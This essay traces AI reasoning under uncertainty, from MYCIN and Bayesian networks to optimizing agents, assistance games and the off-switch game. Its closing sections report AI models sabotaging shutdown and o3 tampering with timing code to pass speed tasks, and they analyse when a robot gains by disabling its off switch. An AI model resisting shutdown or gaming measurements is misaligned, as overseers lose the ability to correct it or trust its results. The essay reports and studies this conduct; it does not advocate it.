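Heckerman traces the trouble to two properties of logical rules. Once a program has proved that the alarm is ringing, it can use that fact regardless of how it was proved or what else the program knows. These properties let people write rules one at a time, which was much of the appeal of McCarthy's advice taker. Uncertain rules lack these properties. Suppose three news outlets report that thousands have died at Chernobyl. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, together they give 0.875, even if all three outlets got the story from the same telephone interview.

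Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, proved that the arithmetic can agree with probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and the rules form a tree. Practical problems rarely meet these conditions. MYCIN still matched the Stanford specialists on its ten meningitis cases, so the faulty arithmetic evidently did little harm there.

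### Cheeseman's defense of probability

By the mid-1980s AI researchers had invented several other substitutes for probability. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that none of them was necessary and that their inventors had wrongly assumed that probabilities are frequencies. If the probability that a patient has an infection were the proportion of past patients with exactly the same symptoms who had it, there would often be no such patients to count. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a proposition, given particular evidence. Two people can therefore assign different probabilities to the same proposition without either being wrong.

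Cheeseman used this to resolve a puzzle that MYCIN's designers had described. An expert agreed that three observations supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but denied that they supported "not streptococcus" to degree 0.3. Cheeseman pointed out that the expert had started with a low probability for streptococcus, say 0.01. The observations raise it to 0.7, multiplying the odds of streptococcus by about 230, and lower the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3. They are therefore strong evidence for the infection, and there is no need for a separate measure of the evidence on each side.

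When information is missing, Cheeseman recommended spreading belief as evenly as possible over the possibilities. Suppose a black box is about to print decimal digits. The probability that the first one is a 7 is 0.1. After the box has printed 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, with a thousand of each, the probability that the next one is a 7 is still 0.1, but one now expects further digits to change this number very little. A second number, the standard deviation, can record that.

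How to spread probability evenly depends on how the problem is described, though. In Cheeseman's example, if we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas should get equal probabilities. If the captain then obeys an order to sail to a certain latitude, but we couldn't make out which, equal ranges of latitude should get equal probabilities instead. The ship is then less likely to be in a given square mile in the wide middle of the ocean than in one toward the narrow ends. Cheeseman thought careful analysis of each problem would settle such questions. That only partly answers McCarthy and Hayes's complaint about missing information, because somebody still has to do the analysis.

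Cheeseman also relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which is meant to show that any measure of plausibility that uses a single real number and meets a few reasonable conditions must obey the laws of probability. On this view, logic is an approximation to probability. It saves work because one proof is enough to establish a conclusion, whereas calculating a probability requires considering all the relevant evidence. Cheeseman therefore proposed a compromise in which a program treats propositions with probabilities close to 1 as certain and reasons from them logically.

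### How small errors add up

This compromise works better for short proofs than for long ones. Suppose that each premise is true with probability 0.999. The probability that all of them are true depends on how their errors are related:

| Number of premises | If the errors are independent | In the worst case | If all the premises stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
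| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-435}$ | 0 | 0.999 |

The worst case comes from a bound that requires no assumption about independence. If premise $i$ is false with probability $\varepsilon_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one premise is false}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

So the chances of error add up at most. With ten premises, the chance that something is wrong can't exceed 1%. With a thousand, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. (A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so these are lower limits on the probability of the conclusion.)

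Treating high probabilities as certainties can lead to a contradiction, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961 in what became known as the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. A program that treats 0.999 as certain will accept that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on through ticket 1,000. It follows that no ticket wins, which contradicts the fact that one does. In a logic where a contradiction implies every sentence, the program can then derive anything. Each rounding is reasonable on its own, but the program can't keep all thousand results and reason from them together.

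### Circuits and people

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and risks of AI, used the way errors accumulate to explain where logic works well. He thought it well suited to checking the design of a computer chip. Testing the multiplication of two 64-bit numbers case by case would require trying $2^{128}$ pairs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A proof covers them all, and it can run to a million steps because each step preserves truth and transistors almost always behave as described. If the premises were true only 999 times in 1,000, he wrote, a proof of ten steps might still be reliable, but one of a million steps would not.

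Yudkowsky contrasted this with a program that deduces that Socrates is mortal from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal". The program does only a small part of the work, because someone else has already noticed that humans form a useful category, looked at Socrates and decided that he belongs in it. Yudkowsky concluded that logic-based AI failed because it did not use the right mathematics on the interesting parts of the problem, and that its failure was not evidence against reason or mathematics in general.

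The arithmetic is right if one counts premises rather than steps. A million-step proof may reuse the same twenty premises, and then only twenty things can be wrong. A chip is demanding because the premise about transistors has to hold for every one of them. With a hundred million transistors, the bound above guarantees a 99% chance that all of them work only if each one's probability of failure is at most one in ten billion. Engineers usually come close to this, but in 2021 a team at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes computed wrong results. The proof about the design could not rule out these errors, because its premise about transistors was false of those cores.

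Provers and tax programs handle human categories such as "employee with permission to read this file" and "taxpayer under 65" well, because institutions decide who belongs and keep records of it. Yudkowsky's distinction between circuits and human categories is therefore misplaced. Engineers similarly build transistors to fit their description and discard the ones that don't. Nobody does the same for corridors, friends or infections, but short proofs about them can still be useful. The delivery robot's first knowledge base had seven sentences, and if each were independently true with probability 0.999, all seven would hold 99.3% of the time.

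### Pearl's networks

Yudkowsky's preferred mathematics for uncertainty was the Bayesian network. Several people had invented versions of it, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl made it a standard tool of AI in the 1980s. The designer draws a node for each thing that may or may not be so, and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. A missing arrow between two nodes means that neither directly influences the other.

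*Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, uses an alarm example that it credits to Pearl. Burglaries and earthquakes can both set off the alarm, and two neighbors, John and Mary, may call when they hear it. The probabilities of all five events together are the product of the five tables:

$$P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B)\,P(E)\,P(A \mid B, E)\,P(J \mid A)\,P(M \mid A)$$

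The tables contain ten numbers, while a full list of combinations would need 31. With more nodes the difference can be enormous, which is the best reply to the worry that the numbers can't be obtained. The designer can also state the probabilities in whichever direction is easier. According to Heckerman, doctors would rather estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how often the symptom indicates the disease.

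In the textbook, the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002. If we treat these as daily probabilities, a million days look like this:

| What happens | Days | Probability that the alarm rings | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 0.94 | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 0.29 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.001 | 997 |
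| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **2,516** |

The alarm rings on 2,516 days, and there is a burglary on 940 of them, so if we know only that the alarm is ringing, the probability of a burglary is 37%. If we then learn that there has been an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain, and a burglary occurs on 2 of 581 days, or 0.3%. The earthquake explains the alarm away, as Holmes expected. Certainty factors could not represent this effect. If the alarm is silent, news of an earthquake hardly changes the probability of a burglary.

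Giving up the suspicion of a burglary is nonmonotonic reasoning. In default logic, somebody would have to write an exception for earthquakes into the rule about alarms, but here the change in belief follows from the four probabilities in the table.

The table also helps with part of the qualification problem. A burglary may fail to set off the alarm because the battery is flat, a mouse has chewed the wire or the burglar has disabled it. The designer does not have to list these possibilities, because the 6% of burglaries without an alarm covers all of them. The 0.001 in the last row likewise covers every unlisted reason why an alarm might ring. However, the program can't distinguish between causes that are grouped in this way, such as a flat battery and a chewed wire.

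Reasoning with networks can still require working through a large number of cases. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula in propositional logic can be satisfied. Programs for large networks usually compute approximations instead.

### When the alarm changes

Some changes in the world are easy to enter in a network. If burglaries become twice as common, the designer changes one number, from 0.001 to 0.002, and the probability of a burglary given an alarm rises from 37% to 54%. Someone who had stored the rule "an alarm means a burglary, 37%" would have to estimate the percentage again. Heckerman makes the same point about medicine, where how often a disease causes a symptom is fairly stable, but what the symptom indicates depends on which diseases are going around.

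Probabilities can also make a belief weaken over time, which neither an axiom nor a default does by itself. Suppose Kim has a 0.1% chance of changing offices on any given day. If nobody has reported anything since Kim was last known to be in room 123, the probability that Kim is still there is 0.69 after a year and 0.48 after two. The robot might then phone before setting out. The same approach distinguishes a gun loaded a minute ago from one loaded several years ago, which Hanks and McDermott's axioms did not do.

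Suppose the alarm's sensor wears out, and the probability of a false alarm on a day with neither a burglary nor an earthquake rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The last row of the table should now have 9,970 alarms instead of 997. The correct probability of a burglary, given an alarm, falls to about 8%, but the network still gives 37% until someone revises the table. This is a concept shift, like Kim's move to room 210. The network has probabilities for burglaries, earthquakes and alarms, but not for the possibility that one of its tables is wrong.

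The worn sensor produces an alarm about every 87 days, while the old table implies one about every 400. A householder who kept a diary might notice evidence of the change, four alarms in a year instead of one, but the calculation of the probability of a burglary does not use how often the alarm has rung.

A designer can also treat the false-alarm rate as unknown and estimate it from experience. This helps, but it usually assumes that the rate is constant. If the sensor worked properly for ten years and has been faulty for one, the average rate over all eleven years is about 0.0018, and the network gives 28%. If the designer uses only the last year, the estimate is close to 0.01 but rests on about four false alarms. The designer could let the rate drift, but would then have to specify how fast sensors wear out. In each case, the probabilities cover only the uncertainty that the designer thought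 to include, and the rest of the model remains a premise.

### Many houses, and an unknown number of them

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of nodes, so it has no general way to represent objects and the relations between them. Propositional logic has the same limit, since it joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but has no variables. Russell (2015) writes in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that the rules of chess take about one page in predicate logic, which does have variables, and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic.

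If five houses stand in two earthquake regions, the designer needs five nodes for burglaries, five for alarms and two for earthquakes, with copies of the same table for each house. Researchers first wrote ordinary programs to generate the copies. Later they designed languages in which one general statement covers every house: the probability that a house's alarm rings depends on whether there is a burglary there and whether there is an earthquake in its region. This resembles a rule in predicate logic, but it has a table of probabilities in place of a conclusion.

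A more direct approach was to attach probabilities to logical sentences. In 1964, five years before McCarthy and Hayes raised their objection, Haim Gaifman had worked out how to do this coherently for sentences with "for all" and "there exists". But the probabilities of some sentences rarely determine the probabilities of others. If the probability of "a burglary or an earthquake" is 0.003, the burglary may account for nearly all of it or almost none. To get a single answer to every question, Gaifman needed a probability for every sentence about particular things, and infinitely many further conditions.

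Markov logic, introduced by Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos in 2006, fills the gaps automatically. The designer gives each logical formula a weight $w_i$. The probability of a possible world $\omega$ is then

$$P(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(\omega)\Big)$$

where $n_i(\omega)$ is the number of cases in which formula $i$ holds in that world, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a weight of 3, each exception makes a world about 20 times less probable, but not impossible. The robot's rule about corridors can therefore have five exceptions and still be useful, which meets McCarthy and Hayes's concern about "for all" in a practical way. Domingos and Lowd (2019) list applications in language understanding, robotics, social networks and computational biology.

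Russell objects that weights learned in one setting don't carry over to a setting with a different number of objects. Suppose the only formula is "if the elevator is broken, parcel p is late", with a weight of 3, and nobody has observed anything. The probability that the elevator is broken is then 34% if the building has one parcel and 0.2% if it has ten. For each parcel, a working elevator satisfies the formula whether or not the parcel is late, so every extra parcel makes a working elevator more probable. In a Bayesian network the elevator would have its own probability, and unobserved parcels could not change it.

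Markov logic can express the better model too, as its supporters point out, but the designer has to know that the simpler one will fail. The failure is a kind of distribution shift, since a model that worked for a small office may give absurd answers in a large one.

Russell himself prefers open-universe models, which allow uncertainty about what exists. As in predicate logic, two names may refer to the same thing, and there may be things that nobody has listed. In BLOG, a language that Brian Milch, Russell and others published in 2005, a designer can give probabilities for the number of things of each type. If there are one to three earthquake regions with up to four houses each, the alarm example has 317,680,374 possible worlds.

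The extra freedom is useful when a program must work out which objects exist from messy data. In 2002 the research index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and Norvig, because people cite the same book in many ways. A model of how authors write papers and how people miscopy the titles had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four test sets.

In a probabilistic programming language, the designer writes an ordinary program that makes random choices, then fixes some of its results and asks how probable the others are. For example, if a program rolls three dice and the total is 13, the probability that the second die is even is 4/7, because 12 of the 21 ways to roll 13 have an even second die. Since a program can create new objects as it runs, this approach also suits problems in which the number of things is unknown. Statisticians now routinely use such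 languages, including Stan and PyMC. Stan, however, like a Bayesian network, requires the number of unknown quantities to be fixed before the calculation starts.

### An open-universe model at work

In 2015 Russell wrote that general-purpose methods for answering questions in these languages were still too slow, and that most real applications needed a custom algorithm. Researchers on Markov logic thought he was too pessimistic. Much of the newer research combines these languages with neural networks, but one of Russell's examples has been in use for years without them.

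NET-VISA helps monitor the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. Stations around the world send it a stream of signals, about 90% of them false alarms, and it looks for the set of earthquakes and explosions that best explains them. Nobody can list these events in advance, so the model has to be open. For 2009, the monitoring organization's older automatic system missed 27.4% of events between magnitudes 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. Analysts have used it alongside the older system since 2018.

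Like the householder with the worn sensor, the people who run NET-VISA have to decide how much of the past to learn from. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrains every week. Experts worried that an error in a training run could disrupt operations, so Shashkin and colleagues trained a version on ten years of data instead of three months and compared the results for 13 May to 8 July with the analysts' list of events. Overlap with that list rose from 0.770 to 0.780, and a combined measure of error, which counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

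The longer record was slightly better, as expected if earthquakes and stations behave much as they did years ago. Eight weeks is too short to show how the longer record would perform after a station's equipment changed. NET-VISA still relies on a search method written for this one model, so it is evidence for open-universe models but not for a general reasoning program that anyone could give facts to.

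### The logicians' replies

In Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic*, David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues against the claim that probability is all one needs. He points out that Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic. His example is the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests suggest that Arthur and Harold are each a father of an animal named Edward, with probability 0.99 for each. This should weaken the general belief, but probability theory alone cannot express "every" or "exactly one", so it does not determine how.

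Formulas can mix logic and probability, as in "the probability is 0.8 that every snark has a 0.4 probability of being a boojum". Chapman asks what this means if the true figure is 0.400001, and what one should believe about snarks in the remaining 20% of cases. Languages such as BLOG avoid these questions by limiting where probabilities can appear. So Chapman is right to reject Cheeseman's broadest claim, but these languages already do much of what Chapman says probability can't do alone.

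Standard probability theory also gives every logical truth a probability of 1. It therefore cannot represent doubt about whether a particular large number is prime, although Cheeseman treated such doubts as ordinary probabilities.

McCarthy gave a different reply in 1986, when he suggested that one use of circumscription was as a streamlined form of probability for cases in which nobody can obtain the numbers. On this reading, the probability that a bird can't fly is infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. A thousand infinitesimals still add up to an infinitesimal, so the lottery paradox does not arise. This would explain why defaults seem safe to combine.

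Real exceptions are more common than that. If each corridor is blocked on 5% of days, independently of the others, a robot that treats "corridors are clear" as a default will conclude that a route through ten of them is open, and it will be wrong on about four days in ten.

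## How known facts and known goals shaped the idea of an optimizing agent

Suppose that obstacles block a robot's route on four days in ten. Whether the robot should set out anyway depends on what a late parcel costs and what else it could do, so a probability leads to an action only in combination with an objective. The designers of early agents (systems that perceive and act) mostly avoided this kind of weighing, because they assumed that an agent already knew:

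- the state of the world, such as where Kim is and which doors are open;
- the effects of its actions, such as where a box will be after a push;
- its objective, such as getting the parcel to Kim.

An agent that knows all the relevant facts and its goal can choose what to do by deduction or search. The last assumption AI researchers questioned was that the agent knows its goal, and many systems still rely on it.

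### Goals that somebody else has chosen

Newell, Simon and Shaw built all three assumptions into the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they started in 1957. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in a table for actions that reduce differences of that type. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

Newell and Simon later illustrated the method with a man who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where the boy is and where he should be is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't run without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the man can telephone the shop to say he needs one.

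The man knows that the battery is at fault, not the starter motor, and that a new battery will fix the car. He also assumes that the boy should go to nursery school today. A parent with a broken car might well reconsider that, but GPS could not, because it measured every difference against the goal.

STRIPS, the planner that Fikes and Nilsson built, chose actions to reach goals that it treated as correct. The reasoning program that McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 did much the same.

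Planning researchers still start from these assumptions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines the standard model as a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a set of goal states $S_G$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a function

$$\delta : S \times A \rightarrow S$$

that gives the one state to which each action leads. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $s_0$ to any state in $S_G$. The initial state, the function and the goal states correspond to the three things that the agent knows. A state is either in $S_G$ or not, so the model has no way to represent almost reaching a goal, or reaching it at too high a price, unless the designer adds costs.

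Fern's lecture slides, *Classical STRIPS Planning*, compare this model with the Markov decision process (MDP), a widely used probabilistic model. In an MDP, actions have random results, and the agent maximizes its expected reward over its lifetime instead of achieving a goal condition. The agent still perceives everything perfectly, and its own actions are still the only source of change.

### Newell's principle of rationality

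Newell (1980) condensed this picture of an agent into a single law in *The Knowledge Level*, which he presented as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and published in a journal in 1982. He described an agent as having a body that can act, some knowledge and some goals. The law, which he called the principle of rationality, is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

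An optimizing agent chooses its actions by how well they serve an objective. Newell's agent does not yet do this. He pointed out that his principle contains no notion of "best", so if two actions both lead to the goal, the agent selects both as candidates. If it also has the goal of spending little, it prefers an action that achieves both goals. If no action does, it needs preferences between the goals, and if the outcomes are uncertain, it needs something like expected values.

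Newell thought that such additions would always leave some of an agent's choices undetermined. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess secretly signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. She knows what is behind each door, but her knowledge and her conflicting goals do not determine which door she points to. Stipulating a complete set of preferences would fix every choice, but Newell thought that this meant giving up on explaining actions by what an agent knows about the world.

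The principle also assumes that if an agent's knowledge consists of logical sentences, the agent knows everything that follows from them. This idealization, known as logical omniscience, ignores the trouble that programs like QA3 had in finding proofs. Newell defended it as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedroom, but poorly for predicting what someone knows shortly after reading a new set of mathematical axioms.

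### Choosing the best action

The idea of maximizing something came from a separate tradition, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces back to the seventeenth century. Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet a few conditions, one can describe that person as maximizing expected utility:

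$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is an outcome and $U$ is the utility function. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The formula requires a utility for every outcome, but not certainty about the state of the world or the effects of an action.

The trip to the airport shows the difference from deduction. Suppose driving costs $10 and gets the traveler to the flight with probability 0.97, while a taxi costs $40 and does so with probability 0.995.

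| | Car | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if missing the flight costs $600 | 10 + 0.03 × 600 = **$28** | 40 + 0.005 × 600 = **$43** |
| Expected cost if missing the flight costs $3,000 | 10 + 0.03 × 3,000 = **$100** | 40 + 0.005 × 3,000 = **$55** |

The traveler should drive in the first case and take the taxi in the second. The two options are equally good if missing the flight costs $1,200.

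Suppose a logic-based agent has to catch a flight and acts only on plans it can prove will work. If its premises include "the car will start" and leave no other doubts about the drive, it can prove that driving will work, so it drives, however much it would lose by missing the flight. If no premise guarantees that the car will start or that a taxi will come, it can't prove that any plan will work, so it stays at home and is certain to miss the flight. If both are guaranteed, it has two valid plans. A rule to take the cheaper one would choose the car even if missing the flight cost $3,000, because the premises leave no chance of missing it.

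### Simon's bounded rationality

Choosing by expected utility is also demanding. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that the classical theories of choice required people to describe every outcome exactly, which left no room for unanticipated consequences. People also had to assign each outcome a value, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either which outcome would occur or how probable each one was. Another classical rule needed no probabilities because it assumed the worst. Under that rule, a traveler would always choose the car, since missing the flight costs $30 less by car than by taxi. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in complex situations.

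Herbert Simon proposed a simpler procedure than optimizing, which became part of his theory of bounded rationality. The agent divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops at the first one it finds. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. If offers arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next, the seller can't compare them all and choose the highest.

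Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ variations. In two positions that he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations when he looked only for a clearly winning line.

Like Simon's procedure, GPS and STRIPS stopped at the first solution they found, and their goals divided outcomes into two classes. But Simon's procedure still requires a guarantee. A traveler who applied it strictly would stay home, because they might miss the flight whether they took the car or the taxi. To go, the traveler would have to accept a lower standard, such as at least a 96% chance of success. The car meets that standard, but only the taxi meets a standard of 99%. Simon expected people to lower their standards when they had trouble finding anything satisfactory. Doing so lets the traveler choose a plan, but it doesn't take account of how much the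 flight is worth.

### Russell's standard model

Expected utility eventually became the main approach in AI where the agent's knowledge was uncertain. Russell calls the result the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine finds actions expected to achieve it. The objective may be a goal with a cost for each action or, in reinforcement learning, a reward that the machine learns to maximize by trial and error. Control theory, statistics and economics have their own versions of this model.

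Russell argues that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the current state and the effects of actions, but still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. This is broadly right, though some work on uncertainty came earlier. PLANEX was correcting the robot Shakey's false information about doors in 1971, and economists and operations researchers had worked with random effects since the 1950s. Some researchers also treated preferences as uncertain before Russell made the idea central. In 2002, Craig Boutilier treated questioning a user about preferences as a decision problem, in which a program weighs the value of another answer against the burden of asking. But that work was mostly about advising people and had little influence on how designers thought about agents in general.

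An objective can be wrong, incomplete or out of date, just as a premise can. A delivery robot whose objective is to deliver as many parcels per hour as possible may block a fire exit with them. More information about the corridors would not help, because the robot's objective does not include keeping the exit clear.

A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with Russell, repeats his quip that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine only has to work out that it will not achieve its objective after a shutdown, which does not require a survival instinct.

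### Assistance games

Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues people's objectives without assuming it knows what they are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell formalized this in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot both try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it observes the person's actions. The person may also deliberately teach the robot, and the robot can take that into account.

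| Model | State | Effects of actions | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | known | known | known goal |
| Markov decision process | known | known probabilities | known reward |
| Partially observable MDP | uncertain | known probabilities | known reward |
| Assistance game | known or uncertain | known probabilities | unknown to the machine |

Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can learn more about it. Russell notes that a machine that never gets further evidence can average the possible objectives and treat the result as certain. It then behaves just like a machine built on the standard model.

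### The off switch in numbers

The same four researchers analyzed shutdown in 2017, in a small assistance game called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot is about to clear a pile of old boxes out of Kim's office. With probability 0.7 the boxes are trash, and clearing them is worth +10. With probability 0.3 Kim still needs what is in them, and clearing them is worth −20. The robot has three options:

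- It can clear the boxes at once, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the job and let Kim switch it off. If Kim is informed and rational, she allows the job when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so this is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Letting Kim decide is the best option, because her decision carries information that the robot lacks. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action, then

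$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who knows $U$, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. Deferring is therefore never worse than either, provided that deferring does not itself lose any value.

A robot with a fixed objective evaluates the same situation differently. Suppose its designer has told it that clearing the boxes is worth +10, and it treats this value as certain. It still expects Kim to stop it with probability 0.3, so letting her decide is again worth 7, but acting at once is now worth 10. For this robot, Kim's access to the switch is an expected loss of 3, so it would gain by disabling the switch if the penalty for doing so were less than 3.

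### Three ways the result can fail

The calculation depends on the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with. Suppose the designer sets the probability that the boxes are trash at 0.999 when it should be 0.7. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.97 and asking is worth 9.99. If it subtracts just 0.05 from the value of asking because asking takes up Kim's time, it clears the boxes without asking. If the prior gives zero probability to Kim needing the boxes, no evidence can raise that probability, and the robot will treat an order to stop as a mistake. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed examples in which errors of this general kind removed a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He recommended looking for safeguards that depend on one small, verified component working correctly instead of on the whole prior being right.

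People also make mistakes. If Kim gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever kind of boxes they are, then deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e$$

Deferring is still better than acting at once unless Kim is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that the boxes are trash, acting is worth 8.5, and deferring is better only if Kim is wrong less than 9.5% of the time. So the more confident the robot is, the more reliable Kim has to be for deferring to be the better choice.

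Russell agrees that machines have to allow for human error. If a machine assumed that people are perfectly rational, it would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell argued in 2017 that a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve an imperfect person better than one that always obeys. They still recommended that robots err on the side of obedience, because a robot's model of what people care about may be wrong.

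Even with a good prior and a reliable human, the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. At 99% confidence that the boxes are trash, asking improves the expected result by only 0.2. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference: once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to let them correct it. The off switch is there for cases in which the machine has learned the wrong thing and is confident about it. One reply to Yudkowsky's problem is that a machine that has correctly learned what people want does not need correction, which is true but assumes that those cases won't occur.

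A better reply is that the learning need not end, because people's preferences change. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person they will have become by 2035. A machine that expects such changes has a lasting reason to ask people what they want. However, the designer must then also specify how preferences change, and the machine might influence people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

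### What arguments about AI risk inherited

Writers on AI risk adopted the idea of an optimizing agent early on. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, because doing so would help them achieve those goals. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. The agents in these arguments typically have an explicit utility function and reason about how to maximize it.

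Eric Drexler objected in 2019 that this model treats an intelligent system too much like a person with a life plan. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of task-specific services, none of which needs long-term goals. Companies have since built agents that work on open-ended tasks for hours, so his forecast was at best half right. But he was still right that a system can be very capable without long-term goals of its own.

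Some writers had argued that advanced AI would have to maximize expected utility because otherwise it would make choices that defeat its own ends. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that one can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't imply that an AI system will seek resources or resist shutdown without a further assumption about which utility functions such systems are likely to have.

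Early writers on AI risk shared with the designers of GPS the assumption that an agent's objective is fixed, explicit and separate from the rest of the machine. They generally did not adopt the idea of provable plans. Omohundro and Bostrom relied on expected utility, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejected logic-based AI in 2008, although he and others also studied agents that must prove that changes to their own code are safe.

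Their defenders answer that the argument works without that assumption. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 analysis of the risk requires that systems plan and act using models of the world and understand what they could gain from power, but it does not require a stored utility function. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that a system that reliably completes long and difficult tasks has to keep finding ways around obstacles, and that this behavior is all he means by saying the system "wants" something. The obstacles may include a person who can switch the system off.

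In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell also says that some common types of reinforcement learner have no internal representation of their objective. The training process supplies a reward signal and adjusts the learner's behavior to increase it. Without a representation of its objective, the learner cannot evaluate whether that objective is wrong. Russell concludes that it simply optimizes the reward.

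Alex Turner disputed that last step in 2022. He argued that rewards reinforce whatever computations led to them, but that this does not make reward the trained system's goal. A robot trained with points for deliveries might develop a strong habit of carrying parcels and no tendency to seek points by other means. If he is right, people cannot infer a trained system's goals from its reward function. That weakens simple predictions of reward-seeking, but it also means that designers don't know what goals, if any, they have produced.

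Newell's earlier definition of goals and knowledge suits the defenders. He treated knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality predicts its behavior, whether or not it corresponds to a particular structure inside the machine. He added that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behavior one can predict this way. The lack of an explicit goal is therefore not evidence that a system is safe, nor are the theorems about rational choice evidence that it is dangerous. The relevant evidence is how consistently the system pursues something when circumstances change, which researchers can test.

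### How consistently trained models pursue goals

Language models that work as agents usually receive their goals as sentences, somewhat as GPS did, but nobody has programmed them to treat those sentences as fixed. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

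Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous because they also told the models to complete the problems. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in as many as 97% of trials. The rates varied greatly with the wording and where in the prompt the instruction appeared.

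A stable drive to survive should not depend so much on wording. The results fit better with models that pursue the task they are given and often treat a shutdown as an obstacle to it, as the coffee argument predicts. They also support Soares's point that this behavior doesn't require a fixed, explicit objective.

Models can also have good information about what people want and not act on it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. For example, when asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the code that measured the time. When METR asked it afterward whether the user had intended such behavior, it answered no all ten times. An assistance game assumes that the robot will serve the person's preferences once it has learned them. In a trained model, the willingness to serve them also has to come from training.

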